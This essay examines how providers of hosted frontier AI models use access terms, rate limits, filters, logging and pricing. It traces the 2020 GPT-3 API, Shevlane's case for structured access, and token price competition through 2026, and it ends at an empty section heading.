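# Hosted access to frontier AI models: how providers' prices and terms shape competition and oversight

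## What a hosted model is and what its provider controls

A language model is a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. What it can do depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell hosted access instead. The customer sends a request over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer, and never receives a copy of the model.

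A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. A builder is a company or developer whose product runs on a provider's model, such as a firm that sells a legal research tool but has not trained any model itself. The builder's software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API).

Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* explains that developers who release a model openly often cannot find out how people use it or prevent risky uses. A developer that hosts the model can monitor how customers use it, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw the model or narrow its scope if harm comes to light. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled use structured access. Someone who downloads a model has to pay for the machines to run it, but can train it further, keep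 their requests private, and keep a working copy indefinitely. Customers of a hosted model don't need their own machines, but they depend on the provider's decisions and have no say in them.

### The path of a request

For example, a small firm might sell software for checking contracts. When a customer uploads a short lease and asks which clauses are unusual, the firm's program adds its own instructions and sends everything to the provider.

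The request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the firm's account to the provider. For some products and models, the provider asks for more information. Under *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for business documents, which it can compare with registration and tax records, or for an original government identity card from a supported country and a selfie. OpenAI can decline the applicant. It gives no further details about a decision and says that nobody can override a result manually, but a firm that fails keeps the access it already had. When the plan first became public, Singh (2025) reported that its stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use and that not every organisation would qualify.

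Providers also set rate limits, which cap how much an account may use in a given time and therefore how fast a builder's product can grow. They count use in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an account on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and two million input tokens a minute, and can spend at most $500 a month. The highest standard tier allows 13,000 requests, ten million tokens and $200,000. New accounts may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as a guard against fraud and abuse. Anthropic also caps how quickly use can grow, so a sudden rush of customers can produce errors even when a builder is under its ordinary limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits* ties the monthly limit to past payments. An account that has paid $5 may use $100 a month, and one that has paid $1,000 may use $200,000. OpenAI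 says it sets limits to prevent abuse, keep access fair between customers and manage the load on its servers.

The text then meets a filter. Classifiers, separate programs that sort text by risk, examine it before any answer appears, and Anthropic runs them on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. There are five named grounds for declining a request in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*:

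- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological harm
- help in developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- a general category for other breaches of policy

The ban on helping competitors protects Anthropic's business and may also protect the public. The same filter enforces it. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger the filters.

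When a Claude model declines a request, a different and often less capable Claude model can answer instead if the builder has turned that option on. The response names the model that answered. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. OpenAI may apply a milder measure to users it suspects, delaying the start of an answer while it runs further checks.

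If the request passes, the model generates its answer token by token, and a filter checks the output too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop a reply partway through. The company tells developers to discard the partial reply, so the contract-checking firm has to write software that can remove it from the customer's screen.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. These logs may contain the request, the answer and classifier results. With OpenAI's approval, some customers can get zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

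Last comes the bill. OpenAI counts three kinds of token separately and gives each its own price:

Charge = (I × a + K × b + O × c) ÷ 1,000,000

Here I, K and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens in the request, and a, b and c are their prices per million.

Cached input is text that the provider processed recently and has kept ready, such as the standing instructions that a builder sends with every request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives rates per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. If the firm's request has 20,000 cached tokens of instructions and legal reference text, 2,000 tokens of lease and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the three parts cost $0.004, $0.016 and $0.04, or six cents in all. Without the cache discount the same request would cost almost 22 cents, so the discount saves this firm far more than a modest cut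 in the headline price would.

The filters also affect what customers pay. Anthropic charges for requests that it refuses before any output on grounds of biology, competing models or reasoning extraction. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic does not charge for early refusals on cyber grounds. It says the categories it charges for are those where it measures few mistaken refusals.

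### The levers, and what publication does to them

| Lever | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The provider sets and changes it | Anyone with the hardware can run the model or sell its use, so hosts compete |
| Rate limits | The provider sets a ceiling for each account | Only the user's hardware sets a ceiling |
| Choice of customers and countries | The provider accepts or declines each account | Lost, since copies pass from hand to hand |
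| Terms of use | The provider can cut off whoever breaks them | A licence can still set terms, but the developer must discover the breach and go to court |
| Filters | The provider screens requests and answers | Users decide whether to run any |
| Retirement of old models | The provider switches the model off | Lost, since existing copies keep working |
| Suspension of accounts | Takes effect at once | Lost |

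Logging is a form of control, like filtering and suspension, because the provider can act only on what it sees. A developer that publishes its weights still has influence through its choice of whether to publish its next model. Hosts of open-weight models have most of these controls over their own customers, but a customer who dislikes one host's price or rules can use the identical model through another host or run it on their own hardware.

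A provider can raise a builder's costs without changing its listed prices, because it also decides how to divide text into tokens. Anthropic warns that the method it has used since Claude Opus 4.7 may count up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Builders can also lose models they have customized when a provider retires the originals. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data, to new users, and existing customers' fine-tuned versions will run only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

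Suspension can affect people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI answers repeated high-risk requests with errors and a warning email, and if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the whole organisation's access to the model. A builder can limit the damage by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual end user, to each request. OpenAI can then block one person, although it says that it cannot currently unblock an identifier. If requests lack identifiers, OpenAI may also temporarily revoke the entire organisation's access over suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Without identifiers, one reckless customer of the contract-checking firm could therefore cause all the others to lose access. This gives builders a strong reason to do part of the provider's monitoring.

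### Four ways to buy the same model

Providers sell the same model through several channels. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to subscribers of its own applications, to developers directly, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI announced similar channels for GPT-6 Astra: ChatGPT subscriptions, the OpenAI API and Amazon's cloud (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

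When customers use a model through a cloud company, that company and the model's provider share control, and the division varies. On Claude Platform on AWS, one of the ways to buy Claude through Amazon Web Services, Anthropic manages the rate limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. On Bedrock, Amazon's own marketplace of models, some models are unavailable until the customer agrees that AWS may retain data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' data retention for the company's most capable models on every platform, explaining that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Other controls are weaker in the cloud. For example, Anthropic has retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own API, but Amazon's and Google's customers can still use it.

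Routing services are a looser kind of middleman. The builder sends requests to the router's address, using a key issued by the router, and the router forwards them to whichever model the builder names. *GPT-6 Astra Price* (Maren, 2026) gives sample code for doing this through CometAPI, a router whose customers can use OpenAI's models without an OpenAI key. Because the provider's direct customer is the router, it is presumably harder for the provider to tell who is behind a given request.

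Routers also make it easier to use several providers' models at once and switch between them, a practice known as multi-homing. The software vendor Respan recommends that builders whose traffic outgrows OpenAI's rate limits add a second provider behind a gateway, a program that distributes requests among providers. Vendors of such tools have an interest in giving this advice, but a second provider also helps a builder facing a price rise or suspension. Switching still takes work, because a builder has usually tuned its instructions to one model. Even within Anthropic's range, only Claude Fable 5.1 and one sibling model can read the stored reasoning from a conversation with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's servers drop that reasoning when any other model takes over.

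### Supplier and rival

The fourth channel, the provider's own applications, puts the provider in competition with its customers. If Anthropic or OpenAI released its own contract-checking assistant, the small firm would have to compete with that company for the same law offices while still buying every answer from it at a price the company chose.

Suppose a busy lawyer makes 500 requests a month, and the provider sells its own assistant for a flat $20 a month. At the six cents per request worked out above, the lawyer costs the builder $30, so a builder that matches the provider's price loses $10 a month on that lawyer before paying any staff. The provider pays only the cost of running its servers, which may be well below the rate it charges others. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, in which a supplier that also competes with its customers sets its wholesale price so close to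 its retail price that they cannot make a profit. The provider could also release a new model in its own product first, or keep the builder's rate limits low. Because it counts the tokens, it also knows how fast the builder's traffic is growing.

A provider still has reason to offer builders good terms, because it earns revenue from every request and a builder that uses several providers will move its business to a competitor if the terms turn bad. The provider has more to gain from imposing worse terms when the builder's finished product is worth much more than the tokens it uses and the builder has no comparable model to switch to.

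How much power a provider gains from hosting a model depends partly on who can get an account to build on it, at what price and on what terms, and who can lose that access. It also depends on how fast rivals catch up, since a provider's hold on its builders lasts only until a comparable model is on sale elsewhere or free to download. Keeping the weights private slows imitation but doesn't stop it, because a competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation).

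The provider sees the most about how a hosted model is used, unless it has agreed to keep no data. A cloud company may hold part of the record, and a router may make that record less clear. A government ordinarily sees only what one of these companies hands over, but with a hosted model it can at least ask a company, and that company can switch the model off.

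## The GPT-3 API of 2020 and the argument for structured access

Before OpenAI sold hosted access, it released GPT-2, a language model it considered risky, in stages. On 14 February 2019 it announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a 345-million-parameter version and sharing the larger ones privately with partners in AI and security. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August. The full model came out on 5 November, the date of The Next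 Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

The delay gave researchers time to run tests. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The small gain from the August version to the full model made OpenAI more willing to finish the release. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it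 had no usage records of its own to check once the weights were public.

### The API and its gatekeepers

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private test of its API, which ran models from the new GPT-3 family. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights. Its launch post (OpenAI 2020, revised that September) gives three reasons for selling a service instead of releasing the models: revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so large and expensive that only big companies could have run them themselves; and OpenAI could respond to misuse by narrowing or ending access.

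The cost of running a large model is a good reason to offer a hosted service, but not a reason to withhold the weights, since a developer can release the weights and still offer the service. The remaining reasons for withholding them are revenue, which OpenAI listed first, and preventing misuse.

Anyone who wanted to use the API had to apply. Early customers included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet, and by late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. OpenAI also reviewed every proposed product before it could go live, asking what it did, who would use it, how the builder planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI worried most about open-ended products, because a tool that writes anything for anyone can also mass-produce spam. Builders could improve their chances of approval by keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output or limiting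 its length.

The launch post contained no prices, and the test was free at first. Early that September OpenAI sent its test users a price list, which The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* (2020) set out in detail:

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Each extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | None offered |
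| Create | $100 | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 6 cents |
| Scale | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |

OpenAI confirmed the four plans and their 1 October start date to Tech Monitor (2020). The included tokens worked out at five cents per thousand on the Create plan and four cents on Build. Developers who used more tokens than their plan included paid a higher rate for the extra ones.

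Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a free website that wrote short texts on any subject a visitor entered. He told Tech Monitor that visitors had entered 850,000 queries and that the site had generated about 613 million characters. He estimated that this text would cost about $6,000 under the new prices, or close to $18,000 including the instructions his software sent with each query. He concluded that developers would have to pass the cost on to their users, and that only products people really wanted would survive. Jay Alammar, a machine-learning engineer who wrote about GPT-3, thought OpenAI's lead gave it some freedom to set its prices, but expected cheaper competitors eventually.

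### Microsoft gets the model itself

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but the word does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Existing and future customers could still use GPT-3 through the API, which already ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's code and underlying advances. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

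Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*. Two start-ups building on GPT-3 reacted more calmly. In Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI's GPT-3 Model* (2020), Alan Walton, chief technology officer of the games start-up Latitude, called the day of the announcement a "normal Tuesday". Miles Feldstein, a co-founder of the email-writing company OthersideAI, did not expect major changes either, but he predicted that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a tool that competed with his.

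The licence also complicated OpenAI's safety argument for keeping the model on its own service, which was that it could then approve each use. OpenAI announced no comparable review of what Microsoft would build. The licence was still consistent with caution, because a single large licensee with a reputation to protect is much less dangerous than a public download. But OpenAI was willing to share the model with a company that could pay enough.

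### AI Dungeon and its only supplier

Latitude's product was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. It launched in December 2019 on GPT-2, whose full weights had been public for a month, and added GPT-3 through the API in July 2020. OpenAI cited the game in its marketing. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use.

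In the spring of 2021, OpenAI and Latitude had to deal with some AI Dungeon players generating stories about the sexual exploitation of children. The companies gave different accounts of how this came to light. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed the stories in April and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had noticed players publishing such stories and had approached OpenAI itself.

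Latitude agreed that the content had to go. It objected to the terms. By its account, OpenAI offered it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary adventure-game material such as fantasy violence. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real." It chose to build its own. (An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, so the two companies disagree on this as well.)

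Latitude began testing its filter on 26 April without telling players. A mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. To stay within OpenAI's rules, Latitude's staff also read stories that players had thought were private, until the company ended the practice that August. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* (2021) reported that the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. The model turned out to be partly at fault, and Latitude had banned some players for scenes that the model had written. Members of the game's community discovered unsafe text in the data that Latitude had used for its own further training, and Latitude says that it then found unsafe data in OpenAI's underlying model too.

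OpenAI had real power over Latitude, and in this case used it against something almost everyone would want stopped. With GPT-2, it could have done nothing. But OpenAI intervened about nine months after the game moved to GPT-3, so hosting the model was not enough for it to know how players were using it; somebody first had to build the monitoring.

Players who disliked the new rules could also turn to NovelAI, a new company that promised a similar product built on GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control. More than 6,000 people joined its online community within days, before it had released an early test version. Latitude later changed its main supplier and rebuilt its software so that it no longer depended on any single supplier.

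OpenAI ended the waiting list for the GPT-3 API on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after launch. More than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI (2021) attributed the opening to progress on its safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. It still reviewed products before they went live, and it published a list of banned content that included political campaigning, spam and malware. The list also included adult material, because OpenAI's filters could not yet tell harmful from acceptable cases. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

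### Shevlane's case for structured access

OpenAI had built these controls piecemeal. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made a general argument for them, using GPT-3 as an early example. He defines structured access as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or reverse-engineering it to make their own version.

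Shevlane calls measures against harmful use "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and others are procedural. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. These controls don't last if users have their own copy of the model, because they can train the missing skill back in or pass the model to people the developer would have refused. The developer therefore also needs controls on modification and reproduction.

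Shevlane's argument rests on the idea that a model is both information and a tool. As information, it is a file that people can read, copy and share. As a tool, it does useful work for people who never see the file. Earlier debates had concentrated on which information to publish. Shevlane thinks that approach fails for technologies with both good and bad uses, because no level of disclosure allows only the good ones. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but they could do everything with it if they found a substitute online.

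Shevlane does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI held back the larger versions for a while, but the smaller ones it released were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

In principle, a developer could build the restrictions into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane reviews several techniques, including networks that stop working properly if anyone changes their weights and weights that need a secret key. He thinks this approach is difficult and necessary mainly for products like self-driving cars, which cannot rely on an internet connection.

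A cloud service suits the purpose better, because the user has no copy to alter and the developer can set a different rule for each kind of use. OpenAI considered some proposed uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. Shevlane describes how a builder could make a chatbot that only answers mathematics questions. The software puts a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics, and GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern. OpenAI can see the text that reaches its servers, so it could in theory notice if the builder later let the chatbot talk about anything. It can also cap the number of requests, which makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

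Shevlane takes seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He answers in part that governments can regulate access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or that independent bodies can set the standards. He also doubts that publishing models spreads power. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it, and publication makes any collective rule harder to enforce. A freely available tool also doesn't necessarily benefit the weak most, since an employee, for example, can't simply start using surveillance software on the boss.

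I find the second half of that answer stronger than the first.

Letting people download a model does not give the public a say in how it is used. But regulators and independent bodies can check a developer's power only if they exist and act. OpenAI, as Shevlane acknowledged, was deciding for itself which GPT-3 products to permit, and Latitude had nobody to appeal to.

### Telling safety from commercial interest

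A company that keeps its weights private, charges for each request, vets its customers and limits copying is doing what Shevlane recommends, but a company that cared only about profit would do the same. Shevlane grants that commercial factors partly motivated the GPT-3 arrangement, and that laboratories may keep models private for a competitive edge. An outsider cannot tell from the policy alone what motivated it.

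Decisions that served safety at the expense of revenue, or the reverse, are better evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misuse, before it had a commercial product to protect. Reviewing every product and banning whole categories of content cost it sales, which also suggests that the safety concern was sincere, although a scandal would have cost it sales too. The Microsoft licence suggests a commercial motive, since it brought commercial benefit and put the model in another company's hands. The end of the waiting list fits either explanation. OpenAI credited better safeguards, but the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released a large rival model a few months earlier, and keeping the list would have risked losing customers to it.

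The objection doesn't undermine Shevlane's technical point, which holds whatever the developer's motives. It matters more for who should decide which products to allow. To judge whether OpenAI was using its review fairly, an outsider would need to know which products it had turned down and why, and whether any of them competed with its own plans or Microsoft's. Shevlane suggests handing such decisions to a neutral third party, which would help because a body that earned nothing from the API would have no commercial reason to refuse anyone.

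### How long the lead lasted

The safety case for withholding GPT-3's weights also depended on how soon others would publish something similar. In June 2021, a year after the API opened, the volunteer research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, which had six billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. The group released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in 2022. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which it had designed to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but made a smaller version, OPT-66B, more widely available. That July BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and weights that anyone could download.

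An open model of GPT-3's size took a little over two years to appear. Size is only a rough guide to quality, however. By November 2021 OpenAI was already selling versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions better, so a model that equalled the original GPT-3 in 2022 still fell short of what OpenAI's customers could buy. But a much weaker model was enough for some purposes, as NovelAI's early popularity suggests. Downloadable models have since far surpassed the GPT-3 of 2020, and providers now rely much more on automatic filters than on people reviewing each product.

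Publishing BLOOM allowed other companies to host it, which most users still needed because few people owned hardware that could run it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* (2022), a service called Eteria offered BLOOM at four cents per thousand tokens, with its own waiting list. OpenAI charged six cents for its largest GPT-3 model until 1 September 2022, when it cut the price to two.

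## How token prices have been set and cut, 2022 to 2026

From September 2022, OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens, or $20 per million, for its largest GPT-3 model. In November 2026 it sold GPT-6 Luna, a small model far more capable than GPT-3, for 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 per million for input and $40 for output, so its output was twice as expensive as text from the largest GPT-3 model had been four years earlier.

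### What a price has to cover

Each request takes up time on expensive chips. The model reads the input in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. A machine can therefore process much more input than output in an hour. In 2020 OpenAI charged the same rate for both, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now charge five times as much for output as for input on their leading models.

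The running cost is simple to write down:

Running cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it processes in an hour

A provider can lower its cost per token by buying cheaper chips, designing a model that needs less computation, or keeping its machines busier. Outsiders rarely see the actual cost, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, disclosed one day's figures in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). It used about 1,800 chips on average, which came to $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them cached, and 168 billion output tokens, so the average cost was about 11 cents per million tokens, input and output combined.

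The same traffic would have brought in $562,027 at the list price of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because it gave away use of its website and app, charged less for another model and offered a discount at night. The accounts left out the costs of research staff and training.

Training costs the same whether a model answers one request or a trillion. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and its provider expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before replacing it. To recover that cost, the provider needs an average margin of $5 per million tokens over its running cost. If it sold twice as many tokens, it would need only $2.50, so a provider has reason to cut its price if it expects the cut to bring in enough new traffic. But once the provider has spent the money, a rival with an equally good model can push the price too low for the provider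 to recover it. The training cost matters most when a provider is deciding whether to build the next model.

Capacity also affects the price. A chip that sits idle at night costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, so a provider gains from selling that time at a low price. When every chip is busy, an extra request delays someone else's. In August 2026, DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak rates, with the off-peak rate half the peak rate (DeepSeek, 2026). *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays.

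### One model at many prices

Providers sell the same model at different rates to customers with different needs. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra, along with discounts and surcharges. At the standard price, a task with 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, such as reading a long report and writing a summary of several pages, costs $0.32, with $0.16 for input and $0.16 for output.

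| How the customer buys GPT-6.2 Astra | Rate against standard | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for large jobs that can wait | Half | $0.16 |
| Background, finished within eight hours | 40% less | $0.19 |
| Background, finished within two hours | 30% less | $0.22 |
| Standard | – | $0.32 |
| Fast | Double | $0.64 |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | Triple | $0.96 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | Six times | $1.92 |

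The most expensive way to buy the same answer will cost twelve times as much as the cheapest. Some of the difference reflects cost, since a provider can serve customers who are willing to wait during quiet hours but has to keep machines free for those who want answers quickly. The surcharge for speed also lets providers charge more to customers who would pay more for any answer, such as a trading firm or a programmer waiting at a screen.

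Caching, which stores text so that the model can reuse it, is priced separately. On Astra, storing text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, against $8 for reading it once without caching. Each reuse then costs 40 cents, so the customer saves money from the first reuse. Storage for twelve hours costs $20 per million and saves money from the second reuse. Caching prices matter a great deal for agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, because they usually send the whole history back to the model at each step. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the headline prices by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%, Infobae reported. An agent that rereads the same files dozens of times therefore saved much more than 20%.

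Long requests can also cost more per token. For the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by half when the input passed a certain length. Customers who need their data processed in a particular region pay 10% extra.

The largest buyers negotiate their own rates, as they could on the Scale plan of 2020, and those contracts are private. Published prices therefore probably overstate what these buyers pay.

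Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out what menu a seller should offer if it had no competitors and could not observe how much each customer valued the answers. Customers in their model differ in how many tasks they have and how much an error costs them. The seller does best with a menu of two-part tariffs, each a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for more intensive users. OpenAI's 2020 plans had this form, as do today's subscriptions that bill extra use by the token. The paper is purely theoretical. It explains why a provider would want many tiers, but not how long the markups would last if a competitor entered.

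### DeepSeek's cuts and the replies

In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at one yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and two yuan per million output tokens. The model was cheap to run because it activated only part of its network for each token and needed less memory to store information about earlier tokens.

Larger Chinese companies responded within weeks. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced the input of its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba cut the input price of one of its Qwen models from 20 yuan to 0.5, and the same day Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that July that his company had set its price slightly above cost and had not expected the reaction. He believed the big companies were losing money on each sale because their models cost more to run than his. If he was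 right, DeepSeek's low price came from efficiency, while the larger companies were partly subsidizing theirs, which companies with other sources of income can do for a long time.

American companies came under price pressure in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, cost $15 and $60. Eleven days later OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10 and $4.40, and that June it cut the price of o3, its strongest reasoning model, by 80%. It is hard to know how much of this was a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1's release, and it said the June cut came from more efficient serving. American prices had also been falling before DeepSeek was well known outside China.

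DeepSeek has both raised and cut its prices. In September 2025 it raised them and ended its night discount, then cut them by more than half later that month when it released a new model. It launched V4 Pro in April 2026, soon discounted it by 75%, and in May declared the discount permanent. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Karo Zieminski, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from the company's notices and news reports. Less than three months after the May announcement, the new peak and off-peak rates replaced the discount.

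| DeepSeek's own price, 2026 | Input per million | Output per million |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro at launch, April | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| V4 Pro, late May | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| V4 Pro, early September, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| V4 Pro, early September, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| V4 Flash, late May | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, early September, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| V4.1 Flash, October, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
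| V4.1 Flash, October, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 |

During Beijing office hours, V4 Pro's output cost more than it had before the "permanent" cut. Even off-peak, output from the cheaper Flash line cost more than twice as much in October as in May. Higher running costs, a shortage of chips or a wish for profit could explain the rise, but DeepSeek described the change in its notice only as more flexible scheduling. Customers who had planned a year's budget around the May announcement had no recourse, since DeepSeek reserves the right to adjust its prices.

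They did have somewhere else to go.

### Why open-weight prices fall towards running cost

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models. V4.1 Flash carries the MIT licence, which permits commercial use (Exame, *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas e menor custo*, 2026). Any company with suitable machines can therefore sell the same model without paying DeepSeek. These hosts have no training costs to recover, so they can profit at any price above their running costs. If one host charges well above that, another can undercut it with an identical product, so the price should fall gradually until it covers only the machines, the staff who look after them and an ordinary return.

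This has happened on OpenRouter, a routing service through which many hosts sell their models. DeepSeek's own off-peak price for V4.1 Flash was $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. According to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026), the OpenRouter price on 16 November was $0.02 for input and about $0.11 for output, more than 80% lower on both. Four days later it was $0.036 and $0.50. The previous version, V4 Flash, was $0.045 and $0.27 on 4 December, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Its input price had nearly tripled the day before and then fallen back.

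The tracker lists DeepSeek as the source of all these changes, which is almost certainly wrong. DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash on its own service on 10 September, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing capacity, so other hosts must have been selling V4 Flash in December. The quotes also alternate between a low input price with a higher output price and the reverse, as they would if the listing kept switching between hosts. Some of the lowest prices may be promotions, and some hosts run compressed copies of a model that give slightly worse answers, so a single day's lowest quote is a poor estimate of anyone's cost.

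Improvements in the model itself also reach all the hosts. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses 16 billion of them for each token. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reported that it needs a quarter as much fast memory as V4 Flash to hold the text it has already read. The provider of a hosted-only model decides how much of such a saving to pass on, while competition among hosts determines this for an open model.

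Closed models are also sold by several companies, but their prices hardly differ. In *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), the tracker ModelIndex.ai listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, all with the same 10% surcharge for regional processing. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the same prices from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including 20 cents for cached input. The cloud companies compete for customers' other business, but none of them sells the model for less than its developer does.

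In September, DeepSeek announced that V4.1 Flash would answer all requests for V4 Pro, but dropped the plan before it took effect. DeepSeek, too, had limited control over a model it had published, since customers could have sent their V4 Pro requests to another host.

### How fast prices have fallen

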